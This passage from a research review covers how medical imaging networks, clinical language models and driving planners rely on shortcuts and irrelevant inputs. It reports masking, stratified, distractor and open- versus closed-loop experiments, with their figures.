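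### Changing or hiding part of the image

A perturbation test is more direct. An early example is *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019), which examined how surgeons' violet ink affected a melanoma detector approved in Europe as a medical device. The ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, which increased the rate of false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019). This comes closer to harm than the pneumonia experiments do, because doctors could already buy the product and a false alarm can lead to needless surgery. However, clinics can avoid the problem by photographing moles before marking them.

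DeGrave and colleagues swapped the lettering that marks left or right between one COVID-19-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. This divided the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 on the positive X-ray and multiplied them by about a million on the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and swapping the lettering changed the output far more than chance would explain. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These edits show that the model used both features on these X-rays, but not how much they affected its predictions on average.

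Edits like these require researchers to suspect a particular feature in advance. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget and colleagues instead hid either the part of the image that should matter or everything else. Using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive, they trained separate models on full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. Some masks followed the lungs' outline, while others covered the whole rectangle around them so that the mask's shape didn't reveal that outline. Models given only the area outside this rectangle still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74.

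That result shows only that a signal was available. The evidence that a model used it comes from the model trained on full images, which the researchers tested on masked ones. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, it scored 0.86 with the lungs hidden and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. The 0.47 is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, where a tight mask may cut it off, and lungs alone on a black background are unlike anything in the training data. The score rose to 0.91 when the rectangle around the lungs was visible, so at least some of what the model needed was near the lungs.

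A radiology resident with five years' experience then read 75 images to check whether the masked ones still held legitimate clues. The images with the lungs removed included 35 cases of the five conditions under study. The resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The sample is small, and the resident knew nothing else about the patients, but the models were clearly getting information from parts of the images where a doctor in training saw none. Some of this information was easy to identify afterwards, such as a pacemaker, which raised the score for an enlarged heart.

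*Mask of Truth* also complicates the outside-hospital test by showing that a model can fail at a new hospital without having used anything outside the relevant organ. On 22,004 unmasked NIH films, models trained without the lungs scored between 0.51 and 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned quirks of the Spanish archive. But models trained on only the lungs also scored low, between 0.53 and 0.60.

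Masking at first suggested that glaucoma models relied on the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Models given only the disc reached an AUROC of 0.78, and models given images without it did little better than chance. The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, and even the smallest enlargement raised the AUROC to 1.0. Doctors look at the proportions inside the disc, and its overall size is not a sign of glaucoma, so a model that responds to size uses an irrelevant feature of the correct region. Disc size varies between populations, so such a model could do worse for people underrepresented in the training data, though nobody has measured that harm here.

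### Predicting what the image cannot show

Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US archive, to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans. Although bones show neither habit, the networks predicted both with an accuracy that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 critique of the language people use about AI, describes as moderate. The networks could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

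The network could predict these habits because they correlate with other information in the X-rays. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, cites differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Clinics in different places serve people with different diets, so a network that identifies the clinic can predict to some extent who drinks beer. Sex, age and body size may also contribute, since each could plausibly affect both knees and diet. The researchers tried to remove such signals, with only marginal success. Hill reports that when they blocked one, the network learned another that it had not used before.

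The experiment shows that the archive contained shortcuts. The beer models must have used some of them, because they had no real signal to learn from. A model trained on the same X-rays to detect arthritis may not have used them, since it can learn from real signs of disease. Wrong predictions about beans are harmless, but shortcuts matter for the research that depends on this archive. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that 97% trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% tested their models on outside data. Moderate accuracy on this archive is therefore weak evidence that a network has discovered something new about knees.

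### Planting a correlation

Apart from the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues engineered, the experiments so far used correlations already present in the archives. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Ghent University's campus in Korea, introduced correlations deliberately. It used breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients, and the model had to decide whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. The researchers examined more than 100 recorded features of patients and scanners and, where there were enough data, built training sets in which one feature matched the answer perfectly. In one set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test patients did not follow this pattern.

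| Feature matched to the answer | Accuracy on validation data with the same pattern | Accuracy on test patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image turned upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Planned type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

The ranges cover two kinds of network. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients had a test accuracy of around 80%. The field-strength set had more training images than the smallest of these random sets, so a lack of data can't explain its collapse in accuracy. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result for the two strong features.

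Every feature in the table predicted the answer equally well in training, but some were easier for a network to read from a slice than others. Planned surgery leaves little trace in an image, whereas field strength affects every pixel. This fits the theoretical result that training favours whatever is easiest to learn. However, a person may not be able to see a feature that a network reads easily. Won and colleagues report that the eye can't distinguish slices from the two scanners, so a doctor who looked through the training images would have found nothing wrong.

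The experiment shows as clearly as any in this field that the model used scanner field strength, since it classified the 1.5-tesla slices as positive and the 3-tesla slices as negative. But the researchers built this perfect correlation into the data themselves. Correlations in real archives are usually weaker, so these accuracies don't predict how much worse a hospital's own model would perform.

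### Probing a network's layers

Researchers can also examine a network's successive layers by attaching a small classifier, called a linear probe, to the output of each one. If a probe can predict the disease, that layer's output contains information about it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh tried this on networks they had trained on deliberately biased images. Faint noise across the whole image affected the early layers, while a red square in one spot affected the later ones.

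Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same pattern without adding anything to the images. They froze the image network of MedCLIP, a model that earlier researchers had trained on chest X-rays and medical text, then attached 17 probes and trained them to detect a collapsed lung on NIH X-rays. The shortcut they suspected was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its prediction from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network. After that it rose most for patients with a collapsed lung, and among patients without one it was higher for those with a drain. From the red-square experiments, one would expect a late rise for a local object such as a tube.

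This result is only suggestive. Distance from 0.5 has no direction, so the measure can't show whether a drain pushed the prediction towards disease. The final probe's AUROC was only slightly higher on films with drains (0.840) than on films without (0.812). Software had also labelled the drains in the patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five of these images, three labelled "no drain" contained one. A parallel test for differences between scanners on the Spanish archive had only four patients with a collapsed lung from one of the two manufacturers. Those images also had a letter R in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether they were seeing the effect of the scanner or the letter. The probes show that information was available inside MedCLIP and are weak evidence that a classifier built on it would use the drain.

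Earlier evidence about drains is stronger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the same NIH archive and found an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. This gap could harm patients, because those with drains have already been diagnosed, while a patient in the emergency department whose lung has just collapsed still needs a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warned that a detector could miss these undiagnosed patients because they have no drain. The argument is convincing, but it rests on measured accuracy, not patient outcomes.

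### Comparing within strata, and the case for real biology

A signal that surprises doctors may reflect real biology rather than a shortcut. For some years, researchers have trained networks to predict molecular biomarkers from the thin slices of tumour that pathologists examine under a microscope. These biomarkers are features, such as gene mutations, that guide treatment and normally require a laboratory test. A mutation can change how cells grow and look, so a network may pick up a real effect that nobody has described. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review of 110 studies, concludes that ordinary slides contain hidden molecular information. One of the best results is for microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that a tumour's DNA repair has failed. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology*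 reports that networks detected MSI in two outside groups of 771 and 805 patients with an AUROC of 0.96, a result that a quirk of one hospital's scanner could hardly have produced.

But a network can also score highly by detecting a real biological signal that belongs to a different biomarker. In bowel cancer, tumours with MSI often carry a mutation in the BRAF gene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and that half of these have the BRAF mutation, compared with 5% of the other 800. A network that detects only MSI, but does so perfectly, would then predict the BRAF mutation with an AUROC of 0.80. Testing it at another hospital would not expose the problem, because the two features occur together there as well.

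A stratified test does expose it. The researcher sorts the tumours by MSI status and calculates the AUROC separately in each group. Every tumour in a group has the same MSI status, so MSI can't help to rank them. The network in the example would drop to 0.5 in both groups. A network that recognised some effect of the BRAF mutation itself would stay above 0.5. The same logic applies to hospitals. The joint pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues scored 0.931 on the pooled films, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films when each set was scored separately. Ranking the pooled patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave 0.861.

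In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood and colleagues applied this test to 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They sorted tumours by other biomarkers, by total number of mutations and by grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. Performance fell within many of these subgroups. Some of the figures appear in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. For TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer, one model's AUROC was 0.83 across all tumours and 0.77 among high-grade ones. In a second group of patients, where grade and mutation were linked differently, the same model scored 0.61 overall and 0.53 among high-grade tumours.

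These results suggest a mix of biology and shortcut. Most of the signal in the first group survived stratification (0.77), so the model had learned more than grade, but almost none survived in the second (0.53). One referee asked whether the team's two network designs were at fault. Dawood and colleagues found the same pattern when they added models built on TITAN, a network that others had trained on 330,000 slides. Another referee objected that differences between patient populations might explain the results. The researchers agreed that the associations vary between populations, and replied that this is why a model that depends on them is unreliable.

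In a separate comparison without strata, the AI systems predicted biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy on certain tasks, while tumour grade alone gave about 75%, according to the university's announcement, which ecancer carried. Pathologists already record the grade, so on those tasks the AI systems added about five percentage points to the accuracy pathologists could have achieved without them.

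Of the studies described here, this one gives the most specific account of how a model could harm patients. Patients whose tumours have MSI tend to respond to immunotherapy, whereas a BRAF mutation calls for drugs that block the protein it alters. A model that confuses the two could have a high overall score and still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment. The researchers did not observe this mistake in a clinic, and a hospital that confirms the prediction with a laboratory test would catch it. The researchers recommend using these models for screening and to supplement molecular tests.

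A lower score within grade strata doesn't prove that the model learned something false. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, grade is part of the mutation's real effect, and holding grade fixed removes some true signal along with any shortcut. The stratified score then measures what the model adds for a doctor who already knows the grade, which is usually what matters in a clinic. High-grade tumours may also be harder for any method to tell apart, and small strata give noisy scores.

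The test's main weakness is that researchers can sort patients only by factors they have thought of and recorded. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. If they had sorted the films by hospital, a network could still have used the department to help predict pneumonia.

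## Controlled experiments that add irrelevant symptoms and history to a case

A written case history is easier to alter cleanly than an X-ray. Researchers can add one sentence to a case and leave the rest unchanged, whereas swapping a marker on an X-ray means editing pixels and then checking that traces of the edit did not affect the model's output. Since 2025, researchers have tested dozens of large language models by adding sentences to cases. These models accept any text, including irrelevant remarks that a symptom checker with a fixed set of questions would exclude.

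### One case in two versions

In an invented exam question, a 19-year-old student has had a fever, a sore throat and swollen glands for ten days, and her blood test for glandular fever is positive. The options are glandular fever, leukaemia, mumps and bacterial tonsillitis. An altered version adds the sentence "She mentions that her neighbour's cat has leukaemia." The right answer is still glandular fever. If a model switches from glandular fever to leukaemia, the added sentence caused the change, unless the model would also have switched on a second attempt at the original question.

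Researchers measure the effect as accuracy lost or as answers flipped, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 original cases right, and the added sentences turn 10 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, but 18 diagnoses have switched between right and wrong. The negative flip rate, the share of originally right answers that become wrong, is 10/80, or 12.5%. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which adds meaningless made-up words to general test questions, argues that average accuracy hides such flips.

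Flips also need a baseline, because many language models generate text partly at random. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded ethical dilemmas from clinical practice for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all among the leading models early that year. Rewording changed the models' decisions no more often than repeating the identical question did. Without the repeats, the researchers could have mistaken randomness for an effect of wording.

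### Stray sentences in exam questions

The earlier example of the drowsy man and the candy comes from MedDistractQA, a test that Vishwanath and colleagues built from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they took a medical term from a wrong answer and had GPT-4o write a sentence that used the term without clinical meaning. "Bystander" sentences apply the term to someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet. "Nonliteral" sentences use it in a joke or in another sense, for example by saying that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer.

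Every model lost accuracy, by 1.3% to 17.9% with bystander sentences and by 2.2% to 17.8% with nonliteral ones. General open models, which anyone can download, lost 10.9% on average with nonliteral sentences, while proprietary models lost 3.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which reason at length before answering, were the most robust. Extra training on medical text made no consistent difference.

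One wrong answer suggests how the distraction works. In the question, a boy has painful urination and red urine, and the model must identify the kind of virus responsible. The added sentence is a joke comparing a mystery novel's twisted plot to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a "hint" in its written reasoning and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, although the same reasoning included the fact that such a virus does not typically infect the urinary tract. Using the joke this way is poor medicine, but it is a reasonable exam strategy because question writers seldom include a detail for no reason. Some of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from an assumption that exam details are relevant rather than an inability to recognise an irrelevant remark.

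The same team repeated the nonliteral test on 2,904 neurosurgery board questions. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.4% to 6.7% in six proprietary models and by 5.6% to 20.4% in 19 general open models. Six of the study's 28 models passed the original exam, and one of those failed when the distractors were added.

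In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2025) removed the multiple-choice options from 512 diagnostic cases, so a distractor could not point to a listed wrong answer. They asked nine open models to give a diagnosis in their own words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten irrelevant sentences, or red herrings, for each case, and the researchers inserted them at random sentence breaks. An experienced clinician reviewed 51 of the cases and judged every added sentence medically insignificant.

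The largest loss was 9.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its accuracy fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, so it lost nearly a quarter of its correct diagnoses. The larger models lost much less. Cai and colleagues then varied the red herrings for two of the weaker models:

| Change to the case | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| 1 red herring | 35.4% | 38.8% |
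| 5 red herrings | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| 10 red herrings, scattered | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 red herrings in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Blank space of the same length | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Adding blank space did almost no harm, so the meaning of the added sentences must matter more than their length. Most of the harm came from the first five added sentences. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found a similar pattern when it added irrelevant variables to psychiatric cases and asked models for a risk of hospitalisation. The first five variables shifted the scores more than any later batch. A test with a few distractors may therefore reveal most of what a test with many would.

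### Typos, tone and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical facts. The changes included inserting typos or extra spaces, making the language hesitant or colourful, and swapping or removing the patient's gender. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit health forum. The researchers then asked GPT-4 and three open or medical models whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a test or referral.

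After subtracting the flips that occurred when they asked the same question again, the researchers found that the rate of changed advice on managing at home rose by an average of about 7 percentage points, and by 13 points with colourful language. The share of cases in which the models wrongly switched to advising home care rose by about 4 points. Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, MIT's news account of the study, describes a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the study's 7% includes changes in either direction. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, as in the invented example with offsetting flips.

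On a separate set of 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, accuracy fell by about 7% on average, whether the model read the written case or collected the facts in conversation. Extra spaces alone lowered accuracy by 8.7% when the model read the written case. This is hard to reconcile with the Amazon study, where blank space was harmless. The two studies used different models and inserted the spaces differently, and neither study explains the disagreement. Gourabathina and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B, one of the four models they tested, to rewrite some of the messages and to classify the advice as yes or no, so some of the changes in advice may be classification errors.

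### Old reports beside a new X-ray

Hospital software can automatically attach a patient's old records to a new case. Restrepo and colleagues imitated this by giving models up to five earlier reports along with each case's current report. They tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-ray cases, half of them normal.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier reports | Accuracy with earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
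| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.70 | as low as 0.53 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on this task, so Janus-Pro's accuracy had little room to fall. MedGemma 1.5, the successor to Google's small medical model MedGemma, was more accurate than its predecessor on clean cases but much easier to distract.

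GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost perfectly stable, but the task made this easier. Every earlier report carried a date 3 to 12 months in the past, and the current report was always included. Both models scored as well from the current text alone as from the text and image together, so to stay correct they mainly had to find the newest report and answer from it.

Four of the five reports were irrelevant, covering the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee, but the fifth was an earlier chest X-ray with the opposite finding. Radiologists routinely compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, so a model that gave the old finding some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

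### Symptoms the patient does not have

The text added to the cases so far has been irrelevant but true. A false symptom is a spurious input, like a shadow that a sensor reports as an obstacle.

Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation*, tested conventional classifiers on a checklist of 172 yes-or-no symptoms and 85 diseases. They marked each absent symptom as present with a probability of 2%, which adds about three false symptoms to a profile. Accuracy was then 94.7% for logistic regression, 91.6% and 90.5% for two models built from many small decision trees, and 89.6% for naive Bayes. On clean profiles, all four averaged between 95% and 98%.

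False symptoms probably affected naive Bayes most because it multiplies the evidence from each symptom. If the right disease almost never appeared with a certain symptom in training, falsely adding that symptom can nearly rule the disease out. But when the researchers deleted 70% of the real symptoms, naive Bayes did best, at 41.2% against 35.2% for logistic regression. A developer who picks a model for its resistance to false symptoms may therefore be choosing one that handles incomplete histories badly.

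These accuracies overstate how well the models perform. The profiles are curated lists rather than real patients, and 91% of the test profiles were within one symptom of a profile in the training data. The researchers had also trained the models on copies with randomly added and deleted symptoms, so the models had already seen the kind of change this test introduces.

In a conversation, a model can ask about a doubtful symptom. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 play the patient in 85 cases, following a script that specified how cooperative to be. Five leading models played the doctor and could ask questions for up to 20 turns. In one case, the patient has harmless positional vertigo but might invent slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

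When patients invented symptoms, the models' accuracy fell by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell the most, from 90.6% to 60.0%, and GPT-5.4's the least, from 82.4% to 63.5%. Withholding facts lowered accuracy by 9.9 points on average, while vague or incoherent speech caused no significant loss in any model. Persistent questioning recovered some of the withheld facts but could not correct the invented symptoms. When patients both invented symptoms and withheld facts, average accuracy fell to 40.2%.

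Slurred speech is highly relevant if it is real, and a doctor who dismissed it could miss a stroke, so this result should not be read as a failure to ignore irrelevant information. The proper response is to examine the patient or order a scan, but the experiment allowed neither. No doctors took part, so the study cannot show whether a person would have noticed that the symptom was invented.

### Whether language models can tell what is irrelevant

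The MedDistractQA results don't fit well with the conclusion Vishwanath and colleagues drew from them, that language models "natively lack the logical mechanisms necessary to distinguish relevant from irrelevant clinical information". The accuracy of the steadiest models fell by less than 3%, and a model that couldn't tell a stray remark from a blood test would do far worse. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also evidence against the conclusion, even if their task was easy.

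*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from models' hidden states, the numbers a model calculates as it reads. For four open models, the paper compares each sentence's hidden state with that of the rest of the case, as a rough measure of how well the sentence fits. When a distractor had turned a right answer wrong, it was the worst-fitting sentence 78% to 93% of the time. In unaltered questions, the sentence with the most influence on the answer was the worst-fitting one only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less than chance.

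So the models had information that distinguished the distractor from the rest of the case, but still gave the wrong answer. In one example, a Llama model's reasoning labeled a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring, then used it as a clue to choose teardrop-shaped blood cells.

A similar gap appears outside medicine. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models true statements about the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage for 2016 when the question concerned 2015. When asked directly, the models identified 62.4% of these statements as not applying to the question. They still gave the misleading answer in 20.3% of the cases where they had identified the mismatch. When the correct fact was also supplied, the misleading statement changed less than 1% of answers. This may help to explain why old reports did so little harm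 when the current report was also included.

The claim of a missing mechanism is therefore too strong. The evidence suggests that smaller open models often detect that a statement is out of place but do not reliably act on it. This is more hopeful, because engineers can build on this detection, as Hong and colleagues have done in one of several systems meant to resist distractors.

However, a detail that fits a case poorly isn't necessarily clinically irrelevant. A parrot stands out by topic in a case about a blood disorder, but an ankle sprain doesn't stand out in a chest pain history and is sometimes relevant. These experiments can't test well whether a model can judge the relevance of details like the sprain, because researchers need distractors that leave no doubt about the right answer, and those tend to be the obvious ones.

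A model can also appear robust to irrelevant details because it overlooks changes to the case, including ones that matter. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, made clinically meaningful changes, such as reversing a finding or altering a patient's age. In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of these edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer. Keeping the answer was usually fine, since two clinicians judged it still defensible in 98.5% of a sample, but missing the edit is more worrying. For example, when a question about acute mountain sickness was changed to one about the chronic form, a Llama model still reasoned about the acute form.

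### Stronger models or easier distractors

Models that score higher on the original questions generally lose less accuracy when distractors are added, and the leading models of 2025 lost very little in the X-ray experiment. But the distractors in that experiment were also easy to ignore, so the small loss could be due to stronger models or to easier distractors. Separating these explanations requires testing the same model with harder distractors.

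Hong and colleagues did this with open models. They used MedDistractQA's two types of sentence, but had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, write eight candidates for each wrong option. They then kept the candidate that pushed that model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the resulting questions, and neither found any where the added sentence changed the right answer. The table shows accuracy for some of the nine models they tested.

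| Model | No distractor | MedDistractQA | Targeted distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

The harder distractors at least doubled the loss for every model in the table. Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered cut the loss by about 43% on MedDistractQA and 31% on the targeted set. Both reasoning and the choice of distractor affected the loss, but for these models the distractor mattered more. MedGemma lost 8 points on one test and 21 on the other, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without a description of the distractors.

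The targeted set is a stress test, closer to a worst case than to a typical consultation, because hardly any patient will happen to make the one remark, out of two dozen candidates, that is most likely to mislead. The obviously dated reports in the X-ray experiment are closer to a best case.

It is harder to say how far the leading models have improved. The largest of the nine models has 27 billion parameters, so there are no results for GPT-5 or its successors on the targeted set. Cai and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of the apparent progress comes from memorization. The exam questions have been public for years, and a model that saw them in training can recall the answer whatever sentence a researcher adds. *ReMedQA* (2026) found that some models choose the right option more than half the time without seeing the question, which contains the case and any added distractor.

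The distractor experiments described here also include no model released in the second half of 2026, even though several of the papers date from that autumn. *MedDialBench* tested the most recent models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but with invented symptoms rather than irrelevant ones.

### Doctors given the same cases

Papers on distractors often claim, usually without testing doctors, that a doctor would have ignored them. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians with models by having both answer the same questions about rewritten cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison. Ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 sets of judgements, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The rewrites changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message. The majority view of three doctors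 on the original version counted as correct.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual doctors did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 percentage points. Because a rewrite might have accidentally changed the medical content, the researchers also analysed separately the cases where the doctors' majority stayed the same. In those cases, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the five models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points, with GPT-4o losing 3.6.

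This is the best available evidence that doctors are steadier than these models, but the second comparison favours the doctors because it includes only cases on which their majority held, which removes those on which they wavered. The models are also old for a study from September 2026. The rewrites added no irrelevant symptoms or relatives' illnesses, so the study doesn't show how many doctors would be misled by a detail like the cat.

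In this study the models recommended too much care, and more so after rewriting, whereas in *The Medium is the Message* rewriting pushed models towards recommending too little. The difference is odd because both studies used GPT and Llama models and took some of their cases from the same sources. Changes in wording seem to alter the advice in no consistent direction, which would make the problem hard to fix by simply making the models more cautious.

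### What an exam case leaves out

Almost every detail in an exam question is relevant to the answer. In a real medical conversation, fewer than 20% of the words are medically significant, according to research that Cai and colleagues cite. An exam case with one irrelevant sentence added still contains far less irrelevant material than any consultation, so these tests may understate how much such material distracts models in practice. But they may overstate it if a model has learned from exams to treat every detail as a clue, because the model would then be more distractible on exam questions than elsewhere. Exam results alone can't show which effect is larger.

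Exams also guarantee that the right answer is among the options. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took difficult cases from a medical journal and replaced the right diagnosis with "None of the above". GPT-5.2 chose that option only about half the time and otherwise picked a wrong diagnosis. An irrelevant remark could do more harm in such cases, because the diagnosis it suggests doesn't have to compete with the right one.

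The biggest omission from the exam experiments is the patient. In a randomised trial that Luo and colleagues cite, accuracy dropped from 94.9% when language models worked alone to 34.5% when members of the public used them. No distractor in the exam experiments caused nearly as large a drop. Irrelevant remarks may have contributed, but so may symptoms people forgot to mention and replies they misunderstood.

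Newer models still fail most of the 579 simulated online consultations in *TeleMedBench* (2026), which scores clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, released in the second half of 2026, passed 23.4%. The benchmark does not vary irrelevant details separately, so it can't show how many failures those details caused.

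## Controlled experiments on driving planners and perception

A driving model's actions change what its cameras record next, whereas a wrong diagnosis doesn't change the rest of an exam case. Researchers can test a driving model by comparing its plans with a recorded human drive, or by letting it drive and observing the result. A model that relies on irrelevant inputs may do well in the first test but crash in the second.

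### How copying a driver goes wrong

De Haan and colleagues gave the example of a dashboard light that misleads a model trained to copy a driver, and traced the error to the order of events. The driver brakes when a pedestrian steps out, which turns on the light, and a moment later the pedestrian is still there, the driver is still braking, and the light is still on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden confounder behind both the braking and the light. Because training rewards the model for predicting the driver's action in each frame, it can learn to rely on the light, which is an easier clue than a busy street.

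The driver's previous action can mislead a model in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a driver brakes once a minute for two seconds and a camera records ten frames a second. A rule that repeats the driver's last action is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. The rule is 99.7% accurate, but a car that followed it would never start to brake. A model that responded to pedestrians but got three frames wrong would score lower. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls this the copycat problem.

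De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in video games by printing the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, models that saw the number predicted the expert's recorded moves better than models that didn't, but scored worse when they played. For driving, they cite an earlier experiment in Grand Theft Auto V that compared two models, identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That model had a lower prediction error on recorded driving (0.834 against 0.989) but about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with wide variation).

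*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that some researchers do not accept this diagnosis and instead blame the distribution shift that a model's own actions cause. The two explanations are hard to separate because the extra input does harm only once the model's actions determine what that input contains.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, a model plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far that plan is from the path the human took. The plan doesn't affect what the model sees next, because the recording follows the human's path. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action affects the next image. A rule that repeats the last action would do very well in an open-loop test, even though it would crash into the first obstacle in a closed-loop test.

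Open-loop scores can be good even when a model sees nothing, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. They used nuScenes, a popular collection of recorded drives in which 73.9% of the data shows a car going straight. They gave a small network the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command, but no images. Its plans were on average 0.35 metres from the human path. VAD, a full planner with cameras as well as motion data, averaged 0.37 metres. The researchers then altered VAD's inputs:

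| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human path | Plans that collide with something |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Glare added to images | 0.44 m | 0.26% |
| Rain added to images | 0.45 m | 0.29% |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

With blank images, VAD's object detection score fell to zero, yet its plans moved only nine centimetres further from the human path. VAD therefore hardly used its cameras on these drives, which could be planned almost as well without them. Its sensitivity to speed is less of a concern, since a car's position in three seconds does depend on how fast it is going. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) repeated the zero-speed test on VAD and found that the error rose by more than 800%, and that VAD did much worse on turns than on straight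 roads.

Li and colleagues also used a more revealing measure, how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.93% for the network without images and 1.59% for UniAD, another planner with cameras and motion data. But this measure is also flawed, because a planner can score well by planning to stay still. Setting VAD's speed reading to zero lowered its rate from 2.47% to 1.23%.

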